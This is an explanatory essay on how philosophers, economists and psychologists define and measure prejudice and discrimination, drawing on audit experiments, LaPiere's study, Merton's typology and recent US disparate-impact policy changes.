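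Fricker illustrates this with Solomon, a character invented by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are far less capable of abstract thought than men. He has never met a woman who pursued abstract thinking, the books in the library are by men, and the men he knows all agree. Fricker considers this an honest mistake. Solomon then goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking. If he still doesn't change his mind, she says, his belief is irrational and he is prejudiced.

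The philosopher Endre Begby argues in *The Epistemology of Prejudice* (2013), and again in his book *Prejudice* (2021), that Solomon could reasonably keep his belief. In the book, Begby defines a prejudice as a negative stereotype about a group and, through the group, about its members. He assumes that what people can reasonably believe depends on their evidence, which may be misleading. What parents and teachers tell a child is evidence even when it is false, and nobody can check all of it. Stereotypes are also generics, like "Mosquitoes carry disease", so exceptions do not refute them. And people have to interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe.

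Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Solomon is 95 per cent sure that 30 per cent of men but only 10 per cent of women have a gift for abstract thought, and the only alternative he considers is that the figure is 30 per cent for both. If the university admits only gifted people, all the women he meets there will be gifted whichever view is right, so meeting them should not change his mind.

Women Solomon meets elsewhere are a better test. If 3 of the first 10 turn out to be gifted, his confidence should fall from 95 per cent to about 80 per cent. If the same happens with the next 10, it should fall to about 47 per cent. Begby accepts that enough such meetings would oblige Solomon to give up the belief, but until then Solomon could be responding correctly to the evidence and still hold a prejudice. If equal numbers of men and women applied to the university, his belief implies that a quarter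 of its students would be women, so a student body that was half women would also count against it.

Napolitano (2023), in *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence*, objects that Begby considers only one kind of evidence. "American barns are red" is true because most of them are, whereas "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true because of what sea turtles are, although most die young. She argues that prejudices are usually like the claim about turtles. Solomon thinks that women are worse at abstract thought because they are women. Counting gifted women may do little to weaken this belief. But at university he would probably learn that universities excluded women for centuries, which offers another explanation for what he saw at home, so he should at least become less sure.

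Napolitano's objection makes Fricker's verdict on Solomon more plausible, but she acknowledges that it does not rule out reasonable prejudice, since someone might never come across the other explanation. One can say that this person ought to look for it, but Begby replies that everyone relies on stereotypes they have never checked, such as that used-car salesmen are dishonest. It would be unfair to hold Solomon to a higher standard only because his stereotype happens to be false.

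Another criticism is that Begby changes what "prejudice" means. Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, points out that the word usually means an objectionable attitude that involves feeling, and that Begby leaves out both elements before arguing that prejudice can be rational. Vinten describes a test case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who imagines people with different attitudes to the claim that men are more violent than women. One accepts it after studying good evidence. Another rejects it, despite the evidence, because he does not want it to be true. Begby's definition seems to make the first person prejudiced and not the second, which is the reverse of what most people would say.

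Madva also complains that Begby relies on imaginary young men who are almost completely cut off from the truth, and that few philosophers would deny that such people could be reasonable. Robin McKenna, in a more sympathetic review, likewise notes that the book shows when prejudiced beliefs would be justified but does not try to show that they often are. McKenna adds that beliefs that are mostly false may be flawed even when the evidence supports them. In a society that has forgotten a genocide it committed, people may have good evidence for a false history, but their beliefs are still open to criticism.

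Begby's argument for the bare possibility still holds despite these objections, provided that a negative stereotype is enough for prejudice. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a summary of his book for Cardiff University, he says that people who aren't to blame for acting on a prejudice can still have a duty to make amends. If everyone Carter trusted had misled him about older workers, he might not deserve blame for turning Ruth away, but he would still have wronged her. She could ask for compensation without proving that he should have known better.

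The dispute also shows why "faulty and inflexible" is difficult to use in research. To apply Allport's definition to Carter, a psychologist would need to know what he had heard about older workers, whom he had met and how he would respond to new facts. A questionnaire about how warmly he feels towards older people would not provide this information.

### Different emotions behind the same dislike

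An overall evaluation places a group somewhere between bad and good. An emotion is more specific because it involves a view of what the group is like or what it might do. People fear a group they think is dangerous and feel disgust at one they think is contaminating or immoral. They envy a group that has something they want and pity one they think is suffering through no fault of its own. A person can also evaluate a group without much emotion, as Carter does if he calmly considers older workers a poor investment.

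Fiske, Glick and two colleagues proposed in 2002 that many of the emotions people feel toward groups follow from judgements of how warm and how competent each group seems. In their model, people tend to pity groups that seem warm but incompetent, such as older people, and to envy groups that seem competent but cold, such as the rich. They tend to feel contempt and disgust for groups that seem to lack both qualities, such as homeless people. Catherine Cottrell and Steven Neuberg found in 2005 that the people they surveyed felt different mixtures of emotion toward different groups, and that general measures of prejudice often hid these differences.

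Suppose Carter gives both older workers and graduates of expensive universities 40 on the thermometer. He pities the older workers, so he speaks kindly to Ruth and carries her boxes, but never considers her for promotion. He envies the graduates, so although he hires one because she will be useful, he never invites her to anything and is quietly pleased when she makes a mistake. If he feared a third group, he might avoid being alone with its members, and if a fourth disgusted him, he might refuse to share a kitchen with them. Unlike a score of 40, these emotions suggest what form his conduct might take, though emotions do not always lead to conduct.

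The overall score is still useful because it is quick to collect and lets researchers compare groups that arouse quite different emotions. It may be enough to predict whether Carter would rather live next door to one group or another, but it is much less useful for predicting whether he would help Ruth, exclude her or try to undermine her.

### Definitions in current use

Current definitions differ on whether prejudice must be negative and whether it must be unreasonable. EBSCO's *Prejudice and stereotyping* notes that, strictly speaking, a prejudice can be for or against something, but the word commonly means dislike. Dovidio and colleagues, in their 2010 handbook, count both favourable and unfavourable attitudes as prejudice if they create or maintain status differences between groups.

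| Definition | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Allport | Dislike that rests on a faulty generalisation the person will not give up | Patronising affection, and hostility with good evidence behind it |
| Fricker | Judgements that a person makes or keeps without proper regard to the evidence | Honest mistakes |
| Begby | Negative stereotypes, reasonable or not | Dislike without any belief about the group |
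| Amodio and Cikara (formal definition) | Negative evaluations of a group and its members, reasonable or not | Favouring one's own group while thinking well of others |
| Dovidio and colleagues | Warm or hostile attitudes that create or maintain unequal status | Attitudes that make no difference to status |

Broad definitions of prejudice also have awkward results. Rupert Brown's definition includes any negative attitude towards people because of their group, and Fricker objects that this would make someone prejudiced for disliking neo-Nazis. A psychologist could accept that result and say that some prejudices are justified, much as some stereotypes are accurate, but the word "prejudice" would then no longer imply criticism, as it normally does.

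The definitions differ most clearly on people who mean well. Suppose Carter is fond of his employee Ruth and of older people generally. Everyone he grew up with told him that stress makes older people ill. He has never come across evidence against this, though he would listen to it. When a demanding job comes up, he gives it to someone younger to spare Ruth the stress.

Under Allport's definition, Carter is not prejudiced, because he feels no antipathy and would change his mind. Fricker would probably call his belief an honest mistake. Begby would call it a prejudice, though perhaps a reasonable one, and Dovidio and colleagues would call his affection a prejudice if it helps to keep older workers in junior posts. It is unclear whether he is prejudiced under the formal definition in Amodio and Cikara, because he likes older people but thinks they are frail. A feeling thermometer would measure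 only the liking. To detect the belief that they are frail, a researcher would also have to ask him whether older people can handle a demanding job.

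## Discrimination as unequal treatment

Carter discriminates when he gives the demanding job to someone younger to spare Ruth the stress, although people can disagree about whether he is prejudiced. He puts Ruth at a disadvantage compared with a colleague because of her age. An entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) defines discrimination similarly, as treating one group worse than another at least partly because of what distinguishes them. This definition requires a comparison, a disadvantage and a link to the group, and each requirement has hard cases.

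Discrimination depends more on how someone is treated compared with others than on how well they fare in absolute terms. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, Andrew Altman uses the example of Harvard's cap on Jewish students in the early twentieth century. Harvard still gave Jewish applicants a valuable chance to compete for a place, but it gave Christians a better chance. Altman also quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who says that a person can rebut a charge of discrimination by showing that he would have treated anyone else at least as badly. If an employer turns away an applicant for a bookkeeping job because he has decided to do the books himself, she cannot complain that he discriminated.

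The better-treated person can be hypothetical. If a firm employs only women and the manager fires one of them for being a woman, no male colleague was treated better, but a man in her place would have kept his job. The victim also doesn't have to end up worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry gives the example of a woman who loses her job in this way and then finds a better-paid one. Her employer still discriminated against her, because he took away the job she had.

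If Carter rejects Ruth for a job "because of her age", this can mean that he treated her age as a reason for his decision, or that her age caused the outcome, even if he was unaware of its influence. The usual way to check for a cause is to ask whether Ruth would have got the job if she had been younger. This test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Carter rejects Ruth for her age, but the owner would have rejected her anyway for leaking a client's accounts. Carter discriminated against Ruth, even though she would not have got the job at any age.

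It can also be unclear what to hold constant. A 35-year-old Ruth could not have nearly forty years of experience, so someone who imagines her younger has to decide whether to take away the experience too. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that making such a choice can mean assuming an answer to the question the test is supposed to settle.

Philosophers disagree about which groups can be discriminated against. Altman requires a socially salient group, meaning one whose membership affects how people deal with one another in many parts of life, such as a race or a religion. Others allow groups defined by any trait, so that an employer could discriminate against people born in pink hospitals. Defenders of the wider view have to explain why hiring a nephew seems to be nepotism rather than discrimination, although it puts everyone outside the family at a disadvantage. Researchers can mostly ignore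 this dispute, because they study groups that qualify on either view.

### Descriptive and moral senses

A licensing office that refuses to let blind people drive puts them at a disadvantage because they are blind. Some people would say that the office discriminates but is right to do so. Others would say that it does not discriminate, because it does nothing wrong. Altman attributes this kind of disagreement to two senses of the word. In the non-moralised sense, discrimination is a relative disadvantage that someone imposes because of group membership, and it may or may not be wrong. In the moralised sense, the disadvantage must also be wrongful, so discrimination is wrong by definition.

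In Altman's moralised sense, an act is discrimination only if it is wrong at least partly because of its link to a group. If Carter promises Ruth a job and then gives it to a younger applicant who did better on the software test, he has wronged her by breaking his promise, but he has not discriminated against her.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born free and equal?* (2014) distinguishes several concepts of discrimination and argues that discrimination is not always morally wrong. A non-moralised definition, which leaves open whether discrimination is wrong, suits measurement better. A researcher can count how often employers turn down older applicants with the same record as younger ones, and leave readers to judge which refusals were unfair. If discrimination were wrong by definition, she would have to decide whether each refusal was wrong before counting it. From here on, "discrimination" has the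 non-moralised sense unless the law is the subject.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, occurs when a person's group membership affects the decision itself. In 2002, for example, a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men, and an employee pointed to a sign that said "We do not serve Roma." A tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination.

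Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

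A rule can discriminate directly even if its wording is neutral. The literacy tests that Southern states once gave voters did not mention race, but the officials who introduced them intended to stop Black citizens from voting, so Altman classes the tests as direct discrimination.

Some philosophers deny that indirect discrimination is discrimination. Benjamin Eidelson calls the term legal jargon, since to discriminate is to respond to some feature of a person, and a company that never considers race does not respond to it. Altman replies that the result in *Griggs* was no accident, because the state had given Black children a much worse education and the company's test then put them at a disadvantage at work. The two sides rely on different meanings of "because of". As far as the courts could tell, race was not one of Duke Power's reasons, but it helps explain who lost out. A rule like this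 can be unjust whether or not people call it discrimination, though researchers need different evidence to detect it than they need for direct discrimination.

### American policy on disparate impact in 2026

Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, has set out three steps for a disparate-impact claim. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not age, which a separate law covers.

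In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies adopted guidelines on how employers should check their hiring tests. Under their rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a firm hires 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants, so the firm would have to justify its test.

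The federal government has largely turned against this approach. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) describes an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, makes the most detailed legal argument. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so pressure them to consider race.

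*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven. White firefighters had done better than others, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The case shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to discriminate directly, and that existing law already limited what an employer could do in response to that fear.

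The opinion would keep disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, but it would presume that workplace requirements are related to the job and let an employer defend any that rationally serve a valid business purpose. Duke Power might well have won under that standard. One of its managers testified that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, which is at least a rational aim.

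Other agencies have changed their rules too. The CFPB removed disparate impact from the federal regulation on fair lending, in a rule in force since 21 July (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The Education Department dropped its disparate impact standard for schools the same month (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 28 October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records. It had already sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

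None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring their own claims, and state laws still apply, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. An employer that stopped checking its tests because of the opinion could still lose in court.

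### Dislike, group averages and mistaken beliefs

Economists have mostly studied direct discrimination and sort it by motive. In 1957, Gary Becker proposed that some employers have a "taste for discrimination", meaning they will give up money to avoid dealing with members of a certain group. CCCOnline's *The Economics of Discrimination* gives the example of landlords who rent only to people of one race or religion, although they could charge more if they accepted anyone.

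Becker treated an employer's dislike of a group as an imaginary addition to the wage. Suppose Ruth, an older bookkeeper, would work for £20 an hour, and Carter, an employer, dislikes having older people around enough to act as if she cost 10 per cent more, or £22. If an equally good younger bookkeeper asks for £21, Carter hires the younger one, and his prejudice costs him £1 an hour.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains Kenneth Arrow's objection that this should not last. A rival without Carter's taste could hire Ruth for £20 and undercut him, so competition should eventually leave the market to employers who do not discriminate. The objection is weaker if the dislike is not the employer's own. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring fairly, in which case competition favours discrimination.

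Edmund Phelps (1972) and Arrow showed that an employer could also discriminate without disliking anyone. Carter cannot see directly how good a bookkeeper Ruth is, and her test score is partly luck. The best he can do is to combine her score with what he knows about people like her:

estimate = (1 − k) × group mean + k × test score

Here k is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. It ranges from 0 for pure luck to 1 for a perfect test. If the standard deviation is 10 for skill and 5 for luck, k is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. If it is 10 for both, k falls to 0.5.

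The table applies the formula to three applicants who all score 70.

| Applicant | Group mean | k | Working | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60 | 0.8 | 12 + 56 | 68 |
| Older, from a group with a lower mean | 50 | 0.8 | 10 + 56 | 66 |
| Older, same mean but a less reliable test | 60 | 0.5 | 30 + 35 | 65 |

In the second row, Carter marks Ruth down because other people her age do worse. In the third, he thinks older and younger bookkeepers are equally good on average, but the test is a less reliable measure of the older ones' skill, perhaps because its designers tried it out only on recent graduates. So he gives less weight to Ruth's good score.

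A less reliable test, with a lower k, helps people who score below their group's mean. With a score of 50 and a group mean of 60, the estimate is 52 if k is 0.8 and 55 if k is 0.5. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* also gives a definition for individuals, under which an employer discriminates if two people with the same result get different estimates because of their group. Carter discriminates against Ruth by this definition, even though his estimates for the two age groups would have the same average. If he hires only people he rates above 66, she is not hired. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) proves a general version of this point, linking statistical discrimination to how much a group's observable traits reveal about its members' skill.

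Arrow added that employers can make a belief about a group true by acting on it. Suppose a software course costs a bookkeeper £3,000 and leads to £5,000 in extra pay if an employer then gives her more advanced work. If employers do this for 80 per cent of younger bookkeepers who take the course but only 40 per cent of older ones, the expected extra pay is £4,000 for the young and £2,000 for the old. Only the younger bookkeepers will take the course, and employers who thought that older workers were behind with software will turn out to be right.

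The economist Elaine McCrate writes that, for many years, this theory was as close as economists came to talking about racial stereotypes. In the textbook version, employers' beliefs are accurate, and employers who act on them do better than their competitors. But accuracy is not always a legal defence. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could not keep women out of its military college because of what most women were supposedly like.

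The beliefs may also be wrong. Suppose older and younger bookkeepers both average 60, but Carter thinks the older ones average 50. He rates Ruth 66 and her younger rival 68, just as he would if the belief were true. A researcher who knew the groups were equally skilled and assumed Carter knew it too would wrongly conclude that he disliked older people. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed empirical research in economics from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 per cent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. The omission matters in practice because showing Carter the real averages might correct a mistaken belief but would do little to change a dislike.

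### Audit experiments

An employer's records rarely show why Ruth was turned down, because real applicants differ in many ways besides age. In an audit experiment, researchers make up applicants who differ only in the group they seem to belong to, then compare how employers respond. If the researchers assign names or ages to the applications at random, any other differences average out over a large sample, and a gap in responses is evidence that the name or age caused it.

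Some audits use actors. In one, Devah Pager (2003) sent four young men with matched backgrounds to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee. The two white men took turns claiming a drug conviction, and so did the two Black men. The white applicants heard back from 34 per cent of employers when they claimed no conviction and 17 per cent when they claimed one. The Black applicants heard back from 14 per cent and 5 per cent, so a white man with a conviction did slightly better than a Black man without one.

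Actors may behave differently without meaning to, which is one reason most researchers now send written applications. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65 per cent of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent, so a Black applicant would need about 15 applications for each callback and a white applicant about 10. A disadvantage this serious can correspond to a small correlation, in this case only about 0.06 between name and callback, because most résumés got no callback whatever the name.

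Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, sending about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted about 25 per cent of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23 per cent of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these preferences largely cancelled out, leaving no significant average gap between the sexes. More profitable companies tended to have smaller racial gaps, as Becker's theory would predict, though well-run firms may just be better at both hiring and making money.

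The gap in 2022 was proportionally much smaller than in 2004, but this does not show that discrimination fell. Kline and colleagues tested only very large firms, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote to any employers that had advertised in newspapers. A meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and John Lee (2023) is a better guide to the trend. It combined 90 field experiments in six Western countries, with more than 170,000 applications. Over the decades covered, racial and ethnic discrimination in callbacks clearly declined only in France, where it remained high.

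David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button (2019) also examined cases like Carter's in a large audit, sending out more than 40,000 applications from invented people of different ages. For administrative jobs, women aged about 30 received callbacks 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for women aged about 65. Older women with only as much experience as a 30-year-old might seem to have wasted decades, but if they had more, the two groups would no longer differ only in age. The researchers therefore tried both. They found evidence of discrimination against older women either way, while the evidence for older men was much weaker.

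Researchers who use names to signal race assign a name and not a race, so an employer might read "Lakisha" as a sign of a poor background and react to that. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names more common among children of less educated mothers got fewer callbacks, and found little sign that social class explained the difference in callbacks. This makes class a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out for every employer.

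Audits of this kind also miss some forms of discrimination. If researchers had sent Duke Power two invented applications, both listing a diploma, the company might have treated them identically, and the researchers would not have noticed that the diploma rule excluded most Black men in the state. Callback counts also don't measure how an interviewer treats Ruth in person. However, the method can test any decision-maker, and researchers now use it on AI systems.

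### Why a callback gap does not reveal the motive

Suppose Carter rates a younger applicant 68 and Ruth 66, although both scored 70. He may believe, correctly or mistakenly, that older bookkeepers average 50 and younger ones 60. He may think the averages are equal but take off two points because he dislikes older people. Or he may believe that the older group averages 55, which lowers Ruth's rating by one point, and take off another point out of dislike. All of these produce the same decision, which is all an audit records. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for the set of all combinations of preferences and beliefs that lead to the same amount of discrimination.

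Varying a second factor in an experiment can narrow the possible explanations. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. Employers may have trusted good qualifications less when the applicant seemed to be Black, as the formula predicts if k is lower. But they may also have disliked Black applicants and stopped reading at the name.

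Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) found stronger evidence that beliefs were involved. They sent about 15,000 applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after new laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received about 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more afterwards. Removing the question would not make employers dislike Black people more. It seems more likely that employers who could no longer check for a record guessed from race, and Agan and Starr concluded that these guesses exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates. This explains only the increase, and the original 7 per cent gap could have come from belief, dislike or both.

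To separate the motives properly, a researcher also has to find out what employers believe about each group and compare those beliefs with the truth. Bohren and colleagues showed one way to do this in an experiment. It is much harder in an ordinary audit, where employers do not know they are taking part.

### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman argued, first with Peter Siegelman in 1993, that a gap in callbacks can mislead even when the applications are identical. Employers care about qualities that no résumé shows, and those qualities might vary more in one group than in another.

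Suppose an employer wants people whose true skill is above 70, and two applicants' résumés each suggest a skill of 60. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 around that figure in the first applicant's group and 5 in the second's, their chances of being above 70 are about 16 and 2 per cent, and the employer will prefer the first. If both résumés suggest a skill of 80, the chances are about 84 and 98 per cent, and the employer will prefer the second. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how good the researchers made the résumés, even though the employer dislikes neither group and thinks both have the same average skill.

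One reply is that this is still discrimination in the descriptive sense. The employer treats two people with the same résumé differently because of how much he thinks skill varies within their groups, much as Carter does when he thinks the test is less reliable for older people. Heckman's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that a gap measures hostility, or a belief that one group is worse on average. It is also a stronger objection to audits with actors, where the employer may be reacting to real differences between the actors that the researchers failed to notice.

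Neumark (2012) responded to Heckman's objection with a statistical correction. If the résumés in an experiment vary in quality, researchers can measure how strongly quality affects callbacks in each group and use this to estimate how much the unseen qualities vary. When he applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, he still found discrimination against Black applicants. The method assumes that employers value qualifications such as experience equally in both groups, which may not be true, but it lets researchers test the objection.

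Heckman also objected that audits test a sample of firms, while people's wages and jobs depend on how they fare at the firms where they end up. If Black workers could avoid the fifth of companies that discriminated most in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, they would avoid nearly half of the contacts lost to discrimination. But most applicants cannot know which companies those are. Someone who applies to one of them loses time and a chance of a job even if she later finds work elsewhere, and the law forbids rejecting her because of her race whether or not it affects anybody's wages.

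## How closely stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination go together

An audit can show that employers treat older applicants worse because of their age, but not what those employers think or feel about older people. We could safely infer how people think or feel from how they act, or the reverse, only if stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination nearly always occurred together. Social scientists have had reason to doubt this since the 1930s, when the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere compared what American hotels and restaurants wrote about Chinese guests with how they had treated two of them.

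### LaPiere's journey

Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when stereotypes of Chinese immigrants were harsh and American law restricted Chinese immigration. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt, the group visited 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of the 251, a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. LaPiere judged that 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

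Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 places that replied, 118 said no, 9 were unsure and 1 said yes. He also collected 128 replies from places the couple had not visited, and 113 of those were no, so the visits probably did not cause the refusals.

The comparison has several flaws. A waiter or desk clerk served the couple, but the owner or manager may have answered the letter. The letter asked about "members of the Chinese race" in general, whereas the staff met a charming, well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and were usually with LaPiere, a white American. His presence doesn't fully explain why they were served, since they also got service 31 times without him. About half of the places they visited never replied to the letter, and those that did might not have been typical.

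It is also doubtful that the letter measured prejudice. In it, LaPiere asked owners what they would do, not how they felt about Chinese people. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread the study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so for him the gap was between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, points out that researchers can only infer attitudes from behaviour, which includes answering a letter.

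The psychologist Donald Campbell added in 1963 that the owners need not have been inconsistent. It is easier to refuse strangers by letter than to turn away a smiling couple at the desk, so an owner who does only the first may be less hostile than one who does both. Owners would have been inconsistent if they had accepted Chinese guests by letter but refused them in person.

LaPiere's results show that written refusals greatly overstated how often the couple was refused in person. They are almost no evidence of how attitude and conduct correlate, because nearly every place gave the same written answer and nearly every place served the couple. To find a correlation, LaPiere would have needed owners who differed in both how willing they were and how they behaved.

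### Merton's four types

If prejudice and discrimination can each occur without the other, four combinations are possible. The sociologist Robert Merton named and described all four in a 1948 essay, which he later reprinted (Merton, 1976, *Discrimination and the American Creed*).

| | Does not discriminate | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprejudiced** | The "all-weather liberal" treats people equally whatever the pressure. | The "fair-weather liberal" has nothing against Jewish or Black workers but won't hire them because it "might hurt business". |
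| **Prejudiced** | The "fair-weather illiberal" hires fairly only because he fears the law or wants the group's custom. | The "all-weather illiberal" believes that unequal treatment is right, and practises it. |

Merton argued that two towns with the same amount of discrimination could need different remedies. Fair-weather liberals feel guilty when they discriminate, so he expected many of them to stop if they spent more time among people who disapproved of it. Fair-weather illiberals are uncomfortable when they treat people equally, and go back to discriminating when the pressure ends. He recommended properly enforced laws for them, though he thought these might make their prejudice worse at first. He admitted that nobody knew how many such people there were.

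Carter fits the table when he likes older people but turns Ruth away because the owner told him to, which makes him a fair-weather liberal. He is harder to place when he feels uneasy around older people but relies on test scores because he wants to be fair. He is then prejudiced and does not discriminate, but he is not acting out of fear or for profit. He is hard to place because Merton's "prejudice" is mainly a rejection of what he called the American creed, the principle that everybody should have equal access to opportunity. Someone can sincerely accept that principle and still dislike a group.

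Merton wrote that attitudes and behaviour "vary independently", which in statistics would mean a correlation of zero. He cannot have meant this literally, because he also wrote that prejudice often accompanies discrimination. His types show that either can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

### Favouritism without an established stereotype

People can also discriminate between groups they have no stereotypes about. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tested whether merely dividing people into groups was enough to make them discriminate. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they preferred. The researchers then told each boy privately which group he was in,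 such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group". They said this depended on his answers, but they had assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group.

Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. In one well-known set of options, he could give 7 points to a member of his own group and 1 to a member of the other, 13 to each, or 19 to his own group's member and 25 to the other, with several steps in between. The last option was the best for both recipients. A boy who chose the first gave his own side 12 fewer points than he could have, in order to put it 6 points ahead.

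The boys tended to favour their own group, even when this reduced the total that the two recipients got, but fairness kept them from always going to the extreme. Later researchers have mostly found the same favouritism, although its strength depends on the setting. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, people discriminate more when an experimenter first reminds them of loyalty or competition, and less when reminded of equality. They also describe a 2025 study in which Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in all 20 countries they tested, though its strength varied widely.

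The boys cannot have learned a stereotype of people who overestimate dots, but they may have formed a belief on the spot, for instance that members of their own group would favour them in return. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and two colleagues tested this in 1993 by telling some participants that their own payment was fixed, so nobody could return the favour. Among these participants, the favouritism disappeared. If this explanation is right, the boys discriminated because they expected their own group to favour them, not because of any belief or feeling about the other group.

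### The average strength of the links

In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies that measured both attitudes of many kinds and related behaviour. The average correlation between the two was only about 0.15.

Studies of bias have often found a somewhat closer link. A 1996 meta-analysis by John Dovidio and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between racial prejudice and discrimination. If half of 100 employers were prejudiced and half discriminated, a correlation of that size would mean that 34 were Merton's fair-weather types, whose behavior doesn't match their attitudes.

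Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken (2008) combined 57 studies in *Legitimating racial discrimination* and found a moderate overall relationship between racial attitudes and discrimination. Emotional prejudice was about twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. It was closely related to both observed and self-reported discrimination, while beliefs were related only to self-reported discrimination.

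The last result may arise partly because people use beliefs to justify what they do. A man who says he avoids Black neighbours may add that they are noisy because he wants a respectable reason. Another possible reason is that people who answer questions about their beliefs and conduct in one sitting try to be consistent, or tend to choose high or low numbers throughout. *Emotional relevance and prejudice* (2023) used a single questionnaire to measure all three parts of prejudice against ethnic minorities. Beliefs correlated 0.61 with feelings and 0.57 with the behavioural part, and feelings correlated 0.60 with the behavioural part. Both correlations with the behavioural part are far higher than researchers usually find when they observe what people do, and the one for beliefs is almost as high as the one for feelings.

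The finding by Talaska and colleagues comes only from studies of race, and the balance between feelings and beliefs might differ for age or sex. Asking people how much they dislike a group may also resemble asking how they would treat it more than asking whether its members are musical does, which would have favored feelings over beliefs. But the finding has some support from outside their sample. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?*, a study of contact between groups, cites earlier research in which feelings about national, ethnic and religious groups predicted the distance people wanted from them more consistently than stereotypes did.

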